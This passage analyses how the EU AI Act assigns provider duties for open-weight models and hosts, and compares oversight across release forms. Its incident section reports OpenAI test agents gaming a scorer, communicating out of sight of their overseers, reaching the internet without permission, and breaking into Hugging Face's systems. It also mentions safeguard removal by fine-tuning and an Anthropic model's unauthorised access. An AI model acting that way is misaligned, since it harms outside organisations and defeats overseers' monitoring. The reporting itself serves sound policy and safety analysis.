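A host can monitor users and cut them off. Because it has a full copy of the model, it can also run tests as thorough as its skills and budget allow. But it usually has no records of how the developer trained the model or where the data came from. A developer can therefore easily hand monitoring and incident handling to a host, but not the work of documenting the training.

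A host that does this work doesn't necessarily become responsible for it. Anthropic can require AWS to store prompts, but Anthropic would still be the provider of its models and the company the Commission could fine.

### When provider status moves

The guidelines from the European Commission deal with a model that passes from one company to another in three steps:

1. If the developer is the first to supply the model in the EU, it is the provider. This includes uploading the weights for download there. A host that later serves the same weights doesn't replace it.
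2. If the developer supplies the model only outside the EU, another company may build it into an AI system and sell that system in the EU. The model then counts as being on the EU market too, and the developer is still its provider.
3. The exception is a developer that has excluded the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way". The exclusion must cover distribution and use of the model there, including its use in systems meant for the EU market. The company that sells the system then becomes the model's provider.

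If a model's licence excludes the EU, the compliance duties move to the company that brings the model into the EU. That company would probably also be breaching the licence. It couldn't rely on the open-source exemption, because the licence doesn't let everyone use the model. It would have all the documentation duties, and the systemic-risk duties too if the model were powerful enough.

The guidelines don't settle what happens if a host only sells API access to an excluded model. The exception concerns companies that build a model into a system, and *EU AI Act unpacked #27* (2025), by the law firm Freshfields, describes it the same way. The guidelines count a model's first appearance through an API or cloud service as placing it on the market. But the AI Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a host has done neither. The Commission might treat the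 host as the provider by analogy, or decide that the hosted service is itself a system.

### Meta's rule for non-EU companies

Meta excludes EU companies from its multimodal Llama models, but the effect of this exclusion depends heavily on its wording. Meta confirms in its FAQ that companies based outside the EU may sell EU customers products built on these models. These companies can also use developers in their own EU offices, but a separate affiliate based in the EU may not take part in development or distribution. An EU resident who works for a non-EU company may use the models for that job but not for a personal project.

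Suppose a Californian company sells a photo-search app built on Llama 4 in Germany. The company is the provider of the app, so it is responsible for any duties that apply to AI systems. Meta is probably still the provider of the model, because excluding the EU only counts if the exclusion covers products intended for the EU, and Meta expressly allows those products. Meta would then be responsible for the model's documentation, copyright policy and training summary, even though it won't license the model to German companies.

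Meta could argue that it clearly withheld the model from Europeans and that the Californian company brought it into the EU. The guidelines don't discuss partial exclusions, and they aren't binding. But if Meta meant to avoid the AI Act's model duties, its permission for foreign companies undermines that aim. Tencent's licence for HunyuanImage 3.0, which bars all use in the EU, would be much more likely to shift provider status to the app's seller.

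The date of the first sale also affects when Meta must comply. Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025. If any company, including Meta, had put a product containing it on the EU market before August 2, 2025, Meta has until August 2027 to comply. If the first such product came later, Meta's duties would have applied immediately. The Californian company could therefore have triggered those duties without Meta knowing.

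### Becoming a provider by modifying a model

A company can also become a provider by modifying a model enough to significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

The larger Apertus model, with 70 billion parameters, took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations to train. The threshold is a third of this, 2.1 × 10^24, which is enough to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens. That training would occupy 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for about seven weeks at the chip speeds the Commission uses in its examples. Ordinary customisation falls far below the threshold, since fine-tuning on a billion tokens would use only one five-thousandth of it.

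The threshold can be far lower if the company doesn't know and can't estimate how much computing power went into the original model. In that case, the Commission uses a third of its general thresholds instead. The table applies each version of the test to a model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the company knows about the original | Threshold in operations | Extra training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
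| It took 6.3 × 10^24 operations | 2.1 × 10^24 | 5 trillion |
| Compute unknown, no systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^22 | 79 billion |
| Compute unknown, systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7.9 trillion |

If the developer of a model without systemic risk keeps its training details secret, the threshold for whoever modifies the model can therefore be about 63 times lower. This gives companies that plan heavy retraining a reason to prefer models with published training details.

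The test can also miss small changes that matter for safety. OpenAI's experiment on gpt-oss cut the model's refusals to nearly zero, and such training can use far less than a third of the original compute. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because the one-third test is only indicative. But a company that relied on the number alone would conclude it had no new duties.

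A new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it has to document its changes and summarise the data it added. But if the original model posed systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet the systemic-risk duties.

When a customer fine-tunes a model through a host, the customer supplies the data and the host holds the weights. The guidelines mention control over the weights as a possible factor in deciding who made a modification, so a very large fine-tuning job might make either the customer or the host the provider.

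| Situation | Likely provider of the model | How clear is it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes weights worldwide and a host serves them in the EU | Developer | Clear |
| The developer excludes the EU entirely, and another company sells an application containing the model there | Application company | Fairly clear |
| The developer excludes the EU entirely, and a host sells API access there | Unknown | Unclear |
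| The developer excludes EU companies but lets foreign ones sell products there | Developer | Probable |
| A company retrains the model with more than a third of the original compute | That company, for its changes | Fairly clear |

### How hosts choose models and pass on documents

By December 2025, Bedrock had nearly 100 models that customers could use without managing servers, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds 18 fully managed open weight models*. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock adds support for six fully-managed open weights models* (2026) announced six more in February, including models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. AWS describes this as a curated selection based on customers' needs. The selection process could include safety tests, but it is not evidence that AWS has checked each developer's compliance with the AI Act.

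Some companies that resell access to AI models collect the developers' documents for their customers. DataRobot's *AI Policy* lists links to each developer's technical documentation, copyright policy and training-data summary. This saves customers time, but the developers still have to write the documents, and the links may not lead to the right ones. For Anthropic's copyright policy, for example, DataRobot links to an acceptable use policy and a page of voluntary commitments.

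NVIDIA offers Kimi K3 as a trial service and states that it neither owns nor developed the model. This fits the Commission's rule that running someone else's published model doesn't ordinarily make a company that model's provider.

### Monitoring and withdrawal

AWS's rules for storing data depend on the model. When its automated classifiers flag traffic on OpenAI's closed models, AWS keeps that traffic for up to 30 days, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. AWS expressly exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this rule and lists no other open-weight model under it.

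The difference between OpenAI's models is informative because the host and the developer are the same in both cases. Anthropic could require that all Fable traffic be stored as a condition of access, but a developer that has published its weights under a free licence has no such leverage, because the host can use the model without agreeing to any further terms.

Open models on Bedrock still get some monitoring. AWS may run automated abuse detection on any model, and it may block and report apparent child sexual abuse material. It can also ask customers to explain suspicious use and can suspend those who don't reply. AWS may give developers information about how customers use their models, though not the customers' content. This could show the developer of an open model some of its use, but the service terms don't require AWS to share it.

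Hosts also decide when to withdraw a model, usually on a commercial timetable. AWS's *Kimi K2.5* lists January 27, 2027 as the earliest retirement date for that model, a year after its launch, with a legacy period of at least six months. Such notice protects customers who have built products on the model, but it doesn't show how fast AWS would act if the model turned out to be dangerous.

### Who bears the liability

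The contracts on Bedrock suggest customers get less legal protection with open models. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, Anthropic sells its own models there and promises to defend paying customers against certain intellectual property claims. AWS sells the DeepSeek and Qwen models, but classes them as "Third-Party Content" and makes customers accept the developers' licences.

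| Model on Bedrock | Seller | Protection against copyright claims over output |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Nova | AWS | AWS defends the customer, with exceptions |
| Claude | Anthropic | Anthropic defends the customer, with exceptions |
| DeepSeek and Qwen | AWS | Not on the list of services that AWS covers |

The table shows which companies will cover copyright claims over a model's output, though copyright is only one kind of legal risk. AWS covers these claims for many of its own generative services. It also earns money as the seller of DeepSeek and Qwen models, but doesn't offer the same protection for them.

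Databricks also makes customers responsible for following its terms for hosted Kimi models, which forbid using the models or their output to build competing ones. Together AI, in its *Model Library*, offers to fine-tune Kimi models and lets customers remove the attribution that the licence would otherwise require. A customer can then sell a product without showing that it runs on Kimi, which makes it harder for outsiders to connect a fault in the product with the original model.

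The sellers of consent tools under GDPR left their customers with a similar responsibility.

### What Moonshot wants from hosts

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 requires larger hosts to sign a separate agreement before using the model commercially, which gives Moonshot some of the leverage that open-weight developers normally lack. The licence defines hosting broadly, as any service that gives customers meaningful control over the model's inputs, parameters or training data, including fine-tuning. Modifying the model first doesn't exempt a host, because the definition also covers derivative works. It excludes finished products with the model built into particular features, and companies that only pass requests on to another host.

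The exception for passing on requests could apply to Microsoft. Three days after K3's weights came out, Azure customers could use the model through the specialist host Fireworks on Microsoft's Foundry platform, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 reaches enterprise users through Fireworks on Microsoft Foundry* (2026). If Fireworks runs the model and Microsoft only relays requests, Microsoft may not need its own agreement for that service. A customer with a safety complaint would then have three companies to consider: Moonshot, Fireworks and Microsoft.

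In August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the revenue from K3 services on Microsoft's, Amazon's and Google's clouds, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing* (2026). The companies had not yet agreed on the split, data access, or how to audit customers' token use. Amazon listed K3 on Bedrock in September, and the revenue-sharing arrangement took effect, according to 吕's *Kimi与海外云厂商分成模式正式落地* (2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Alibaba's cloud has a similar deal.

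These reports describe commercial terms and don't mention hosts taking over safety work. The public licence requires users to obey applicable laws but doesn't require hosts to test the model, keep logs or report incidents. Moonshot could add these duties to its private agreements, and an audit of token use would already give it some information about demand.

The agreements might instead help Moonshot pay for its own compliance. The Future Society estimated that testing and paperwork would cost about €0.98 million for a model at the systemic-risk threshold. With a 30% share of hosted sales, Moonshot could cover that from €3.3 million in sales. The estimate leaves out monitoring and incident handling, but Moonshot could afford several times as much if the model sells well on large clouds.

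Charging hosts probably doesn't add to Moonshot's obligations under the AI Act. Models above the Act's systemic-risk threshold can't have the open-source exemption under any licence. K3 uses 104 billion parameters for each token, so it would cross that threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens, less than half of what Alibaba used for Qwen3. The exemption therefore gives developers no reason to offer hosts free use of the largest models, which cost the most to train.

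The contracts also give Moonshot more to lose if it breaks the law. *Kimi's Tightrope*, from the newsletter Interconnected, concludes that "with revenue comes regulability". Its argument is about American sanctions, but an EU fine would also be easier to collect from a developer with steady income from Western clouds.

### Is hosting concentrated in a few firms?

Public figures for each host's share of open-weight use don't seem to exist, so nobody can calculate the sum of squared market shares for hosting, as the GDPR studies did for website vendors. Indirect evidence suggests that many companies offer hosting but a few large clouds have a strong position among business customers.

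Reuters describes the major clouds as the main route to businesses for developers like Moonshot. Moonshot's K3 model has 2.8 trillion parameters, and just loading its 1.56 terabytes of weights takes at least 12 Nvidia H200 chips, which have 141 gigabytes of memory each. Large clouds already have the hardware and the customers' billing accounts.

Smaller models are much easier to host. Meta says many companies host or distribute Llama and names 12, from AWS and Oracle to specialists such as Groq and Cerebras. Reuters' sources say Moonshot has also signed agreements with smaller cloud platforms. But the number of hosts is a poor measure of concentration, since one company could still have most of the customers. Fireworks is also available through Microsoft's platform, which suggests that some specialists depend on a large cloud to reach businesses.

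Compliance could further strengthen the large clouds if customers want logs, contracts and ready-made documents, because the cost of providing these grows more slowly than the number of customers. So far, hardware and existing customer relationships are enough to explain the clouds' position. K3's licence slightly favours hosts below its $20 million revenue threshold, though few companies that size could afford to serve the model widely.

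### Complying without the training records

A company that inherits provider status after an exclusion could meet some of the AI Act's duties better than others. The table assumes the company has only the weights and whatever the developer has published.

| Duty | Could the company meet it? |
|---|---|
| Technical documentation | In part; it can describe the architecture and its own tests, but not the original training process or energy use |
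| Information for companies that build on the model | Mostly, through its own testing |
| Copyright policy | It can write a policy, but can't show that the developer followed one |
| Summary of training content | Only if the developer has disclosed enough |
| Evaluation and adversarial testing, if the model has systemic risk | Yes, with enough staff and computing power |
| Reporting of serious incidents, if the model has systemic risk | For its own service, often better than the developer could |

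Even finding out whether the systemic-risk duties apply may be difficult. The European Commission accepts estimates of training compute that are accurate to within 30%. A company can estimate compute from the parameter count and the number of training tokens, but many developers publish only the parameter count.

The Commission makes allowances for missing records, but they probably don't cover this company. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 don't have to retrain them to correct past actions where that is impossible. If information about the training data is unavailable or too burdensome to retrieve, they can disclose and justify the gap. A model that its developer kept out of the EU was generally not on the market by then, so a company that first brings it in now would have to comply in full from the start.

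Companies that modify a model are in a much better position, because their duties cover only their own changes, and they have the records of those changes. The exclusion rule has no similar limit. A careful company would therefore either persuade the developer to share its records or choose another model. Choosing another model is usually easier, since Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 are available without a territorial exclusion.

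## Which form of release leaves more oversight?

An API gives regulators the best chance of seeing how people use a model, stopping harm and correcting faults, while open weights give outsiders the best chance of testing it. An open model run on a host's servers falls between the two. An API makes good oversight possible but doesn't guarantee it. In July 2026, OpenAI took more than a week to notice that AI agents it was testing had broken into another company's systems. That company used an open-weight model to investigate.

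Whether a safety rule increases oversight also depends on how well regulators enforce it and how much use moves out of their sight.

### Comparing the forms of release

| Ability | Closed product or API | Open model on a host | Self-run open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing use | The developer can; regulators can if they demand records | The host can; the developer often can't | Only the operator can |
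| Independent testing | On the developer's terms | Anyone can test the weights, though not always the host's exact version | Anyone with the hardware can test the weights |
| Stopping harm | The developer can block a user or withdraw the model | Each host can, but users can go elsewhere | Regulators have to find each operator |
| Correcting the model | One repair reaches everyone | One repair per host | Each operator decides |

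Even supporters of open models accept that developers of closed models can detect and stop more misuse. AI Frontiers, in its case for lighter rules, concedes that OpenAI and Anthropic can monitor for malicious use, prevent customers from unlocking dangerous capabilities and suspend unauthorised users.

Independent testing matters more now because developers' own pre-release tests have become less reliable. According to Bengio and colleagues, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. With open weights, outsiders can keep testing a model for years, using methods the developer never tried. Fewer people can examine a closed model, but its developer can act on whatever they find.

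Government institutes can test open models after release without the developer's help. In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. CAISI could warn users by publishing this result, but it couldn't make them replace the copies they already had.

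*The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that an open model's safeguards can be removed in minutes with only a few dozen training examples. APIs that offer fine-tuning have a similar weakness. Gomes also cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers broke the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten examples, for less than $0.20. But OpenAI could screen the training data, close the account or stop offering fine-tuning, while the developer of an open model has no such options.

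Open weights do worst on correction, because the original developers can't repair the modified versions that others make. By August 2025, developers had shared over 38,000 modified versions of Mistral's models, 140,000 of Llama and 160,000 of Qwen, according to AI Frontiers. The commentary counts these versions as a benefit because people who know a field can adapt a model to it.

When a company hosts an open-weight model, regulators have someone to contact and there are logs that can be checked. But the host is less able to stop harm than a developer with the only copy, because a banned customer can use the same model through another host. The host may also compress the model or add its own filters, which makes testing slightly harder because results from a downloaded copy may not apply to the hosted service.

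### The July 2026 incident

The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were taking ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test that requires a model to break into software and retrieve a piece of data. To measure what the agents could do, OpenAI had reduced their safeguards. Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages without OpenAI's authorisation, and about 700 joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

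| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| July 5 | After an outage, OpenAI's security team opens an investigation and later rebuilds the affected service |
| July 8 | Agents on the restarted tests set up a new message board and regain internet access |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
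| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack affected its data |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the attack |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |

OpenAI could have noticed much earlier. Its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the people who led the July 5 response didn't know about the message board that colleagues had seen in May. OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but did not run it on these tests. The current version of that software would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

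A regulator would therefore have needed to ask which activities OpenAI's monitoring system covered and who received the warnings. It would have received a reassuring answer if it had asked only whether OpenAI had such a system.

The incident is weaker evidence about the API that customers use. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's standard instructions and software could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) concludes that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the attack as unsafe. OpenAI ran these tests itself, after it knew what to look for.

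Having sole control of the weights did help once OpenAI understood what had happened. It quarantined the research model, stopped the tests and put its largest planned training run on hold. It now expects staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If the model's weights had already been public, OpenAI could have stopped only its own copies.

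OpenAI's records also made it possible to identify the source. Hugging Face had thousands of traces of the attack but couldn't tell which model was behind it. If someone had run an open-weight model privately, there might have been no company with records to check.

### What outsiders learned

Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the incident to the EU's AI Office as well as to the public, and argues that the AI Act required a report in this case but may not in future ones. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company blog post. A reporting duty can't help until the developer knows about an incident, and in this case the victim knew before the developer did.

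It is also disputed whether the AI Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that it may, and warns companies not to assume they are exempt. Keeping a model internal can leave less oversight than any form of release, because outsiders can't download the model, query it or see how the developer uses it. A rule that applied only after release would not cover some of the most capable models.

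Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They received about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, but OpenAI chose the period they could examine and excluded its own investigation and planned remedies. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the published report, although METR states that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions was lost.

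METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the records. It stands by its conclusions but admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future affected some judgement calls in the drafting. An investigator that needs the company's goodwill to be invited back is in a weaker position than one with a legal right to enter.

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted access like that of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes, and suggested making such investigations compulsory for severe incidents. The AI Office's powers to demand information and evaluate models partly meet these requests, at least for models that the Act covers.

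### How an open model helped the response

Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models through their APIs. It had to submit real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they couldn't distinguish a victim from an attacker. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure — July 2026* (2026) explains that the company then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own servers.

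Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. The stolen credentials in the records also never left its systems. Hugging Face doesn't say which model its detection system used, though some press accounts credit GLM-5.2 with detecting the attack.

Simon Willison, a software developer, thinks the incident is the strongest argument yet that unequal access to models hurts security (Willison (2026)). Hugging Face is more cautious and says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It recommends that, before an attack happens, defenders choose and check a model they can run themselves.

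Developers of closed models could reduce the problem by giving vetted security teams a version with fewer restrictions. A company that had not applied in advance might still be locked out during an attack, and it would have to send sensitive records to the developer. Open weights avoid both problems, but attackers can get them just as easily.

### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has begun using its powers, but so far it has mostly asked questions. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If 5 to 15 companies have systemic-risk models, as the chairs of the Code of Practice assumed, the unit has between two and seven people per company. That may be enough to read documents and run some tests, but it seems small for several investigations at once, given that METR needed AI agents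 to get through the records of a single incident.

| Date in 2026 | Action by the Commission or its AI Office |
|---|---|
| August 24 | Sends its first formal requests for information |
| September 11 | Warns that it can restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases |
| October 14 | Confirms that it has sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November | Asks both companies for more details |
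| December | Assesses their replies |

The August requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer extra questions about their additional duties. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler contrasts the requests with the very cooperative approach of the previous year. His firm represents model providers in the EU, so he saw both first-hand.

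In September, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents with OpenAI's agents. A spokesperson replied that it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with specific incidents.

The questions to OpenAI and Anthropic concern the Hugging Face attack and a separate case in which an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) first reported the story. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting.

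By November the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could open as early as December (cited in Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

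The AI Office doesn't have to rely entirely on what developers tell it. It has opened a complaint tool for the public, a confidential channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model. A whistleblower could have told the office about the warnings that OpenAI's staff saw in May.

Even so, The Future Society and other groups argue in an open letter that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations. They want the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing power and test results. They also want it to follow up its questions with evaluations and, where necessary, fines or removal from the market.

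### Developers with no European presence

The AI Office has much less power over a developer with no staff, assets or sales in Europe. Mätzler reports that the AI Office now expects providers to have appointed a representative, but developers of exempt open models don't need one, so the office may have nobody in the EU to contact about such a model.

A foreign developer that sells API access in Europe has customers and income to lose there if it ignores the AI Office. A developer that only publishes weights may have neither. The AI Office could fine it, but might struggle to collect the money.

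The AI Office can test how an absent developer's model behaves because the weights are published, but the developer can still hide most of what happened during training.

Stopping the model is harder. A recall request goes to the provider, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). A host or download site usually isn't the provider, so the AI Office may have to rely on voluntary cooperation. Large hosts and Hugging Face have reasons to cooperate, but a business that already has the weights on its own servers would be unaffected.

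National authorities could act against European companies that build applications on such a model, but many countries are behind schedule. By March 2026, only eight EU member states had told the Commission which national body would be the point of contact, according to 高, though the deadline was August 2025.

### Why the net effect depends on displacement

A rule can improve oversight of the companies that obey it and still reduce oversight overall, if enough use moves where regulators can't see it. Gomes argues that restricting access to models without offering a supervised alternative will push people towards informal channels and foreign suppliers.

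The evidence for this is indirect. Gomes cites a survey in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited public AI tools, and a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted AI chips. Both examples show people evading restrictions, but neither concerns a rule about open weights or measures how much use would move in response to one.

An invented example shows how much the amount of use matters. Suppose people use AI 100 times, and each form of release has a score from 0 to 1, equal to the proportion of serious problems that regulators or outsiders would detect and get corrected. Multiplying the number of uses of each form by its score and adding the results gives an overall score out of 100.

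Before the rule, 70 uses are of closed products and APIs, with a score of 0.4, and 30 are of open models, with an average score of 0.2:

70 × 0.4 + 30 × 0.2 = 34

The table separates hosted and self-run uses, whose average of 0.2 could come from 10 hosted uses scoring 0.4 each and 20 self-run uses scoring 0.1 each.

| Situation | Closed products and APIs | Hosted open models | Self-run open models | Overall score |
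|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 70 × 0.4 | 10 × 0.4 | 20 × 0.1 | 34 |
| Strong enforcement | 75 × 0.6 | 10 × 0.4 | 15 × 0.1 | 50.5 |
| Weak enforcement and more evasion | 60 × 0.45 | 10 × 0.3 | 30 × 0.1 | 33 |

With strong enforcement, most of the gain comes from better oversight of existing API use. Raising the oversight score for this use from 0.4 to 0.6 adds 14 points, while moving five uses from self-run models to APIs adds 2.5.

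With weak enforcement, oversight of APIs improves slightly, which adds 3.5 points to the overall score. But ten uses move from APIs to self-run models, which cancels that gain. Oversight of hosts also gets worse, perhaps because customers choose hosts that ask fewer questions, so the overall score is slightly lower than before the rule.

If a rule is strongly enforced, many more uses can move off APIs before it reduces oversight overall. If 70 uses stayed on APIs with a score of 0.6 and nothing else changed, the overall score would be 48. Each use that moved to a self-run model would then lower that score by half a point, so the rule would break even after 28 had moved. A rule that raised the API score only to 0.45 would break even after ten had moved, or after about seven if oversight of hosts also got worse.

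These totals weight every use equally, but people with harmful aims have the most reason to avoid supervision. If strong enforcement left only 30% of harmful use on APIs, with 10% on hosts and 60% on self-run models, the score for harmful use would be 30 × 0.6 + 10 × 0.4 + 60 × 0.1 = 28. Oversight of harmful use would fall from 34 to 28 even as oversight of all use rose to 50.5.

A single score also leaves out what independent researchers gain from open weights. If they find a fault in a downloaded model, developers of closed models may check theirs for it. Nobody has measured the shares or the scores well enough to replace the invented numbers, so the example can't show which situation Europe is in.

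### Three proposed remedies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, which would stop developers from avoiding tests by choosing a different form of release. But using the same tests for both wouldn't treat them equally, because open-weight models also need to be tested after worst-case retraining, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This extra testing would raise costs for open developers, some of which earn little from their models.

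The harm in the July incident happened during a test for dangerous capabilities, at a company with far more security staff than most. A law that requires more developers to run such tests also needs to ensure that they can contain the models. A government institute could run the tests for smaller developers if it had the staff and equipment.

AI Frontiers proposes lighter precautions for open models, allowing their release by default and restricting them only when there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures can't reduce. Other organisations would share the work of preventing harm. Banks can block suspicious payments, for example, and suppliers can control the materials for dangerous weapons. These measures work whichever model a criminal uses and whoever runs it.

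The AI Frontiers commentary and Amodei disagree less than their positions suggest. The commentary would accept compulsory outside evaluation before release, with the results going to government institutes and the developer recording why it chose to publish. They disagree mainly about what to do when the results are uncertain. AI Frontiers would let the developer publish, while Amodei doubts that openness reliably helps defenders more than attackers.

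Waiting for good evidence is riskier when a decision can't be reversed. AI Frontiers made its case in August 2025, when it judged that the best models gave criminals only negligible advantages. Less than a year later, OpenAI's agents found and exploited previously unknown flaws in other companies' software. OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach similar abilities soon. But a delay would also keep those models from defenders such as Hugging Face.

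Gomes proposes controlling computing and deployment instead of weights. Chips would produce verifiable records of the work they do, and chips that didn't would be limited in how much they could run. An international body like the UN's nuclear watchdog would oversee the arrangement. Countries that can't afford to train their own models could keep using open weights, and regulators could see large-scale use even on private servers.

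This could improve oversight where open weights leave the least, but it would take years to build. Gomes acknowledges that existing chips would remain in use without the new features and that records of private computing raise concerns about civil liberties. The chip smuggling that Gomes cites as evidence against restrictions is also a problem for this remedy, which depends on controlling chips.

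Small models are the hardest case because they run on ordinary computers, which such a system would probably not cover. Removing a model's safeguards also takes so little computing power that a limit low enough to prevent it would block much harmless work.
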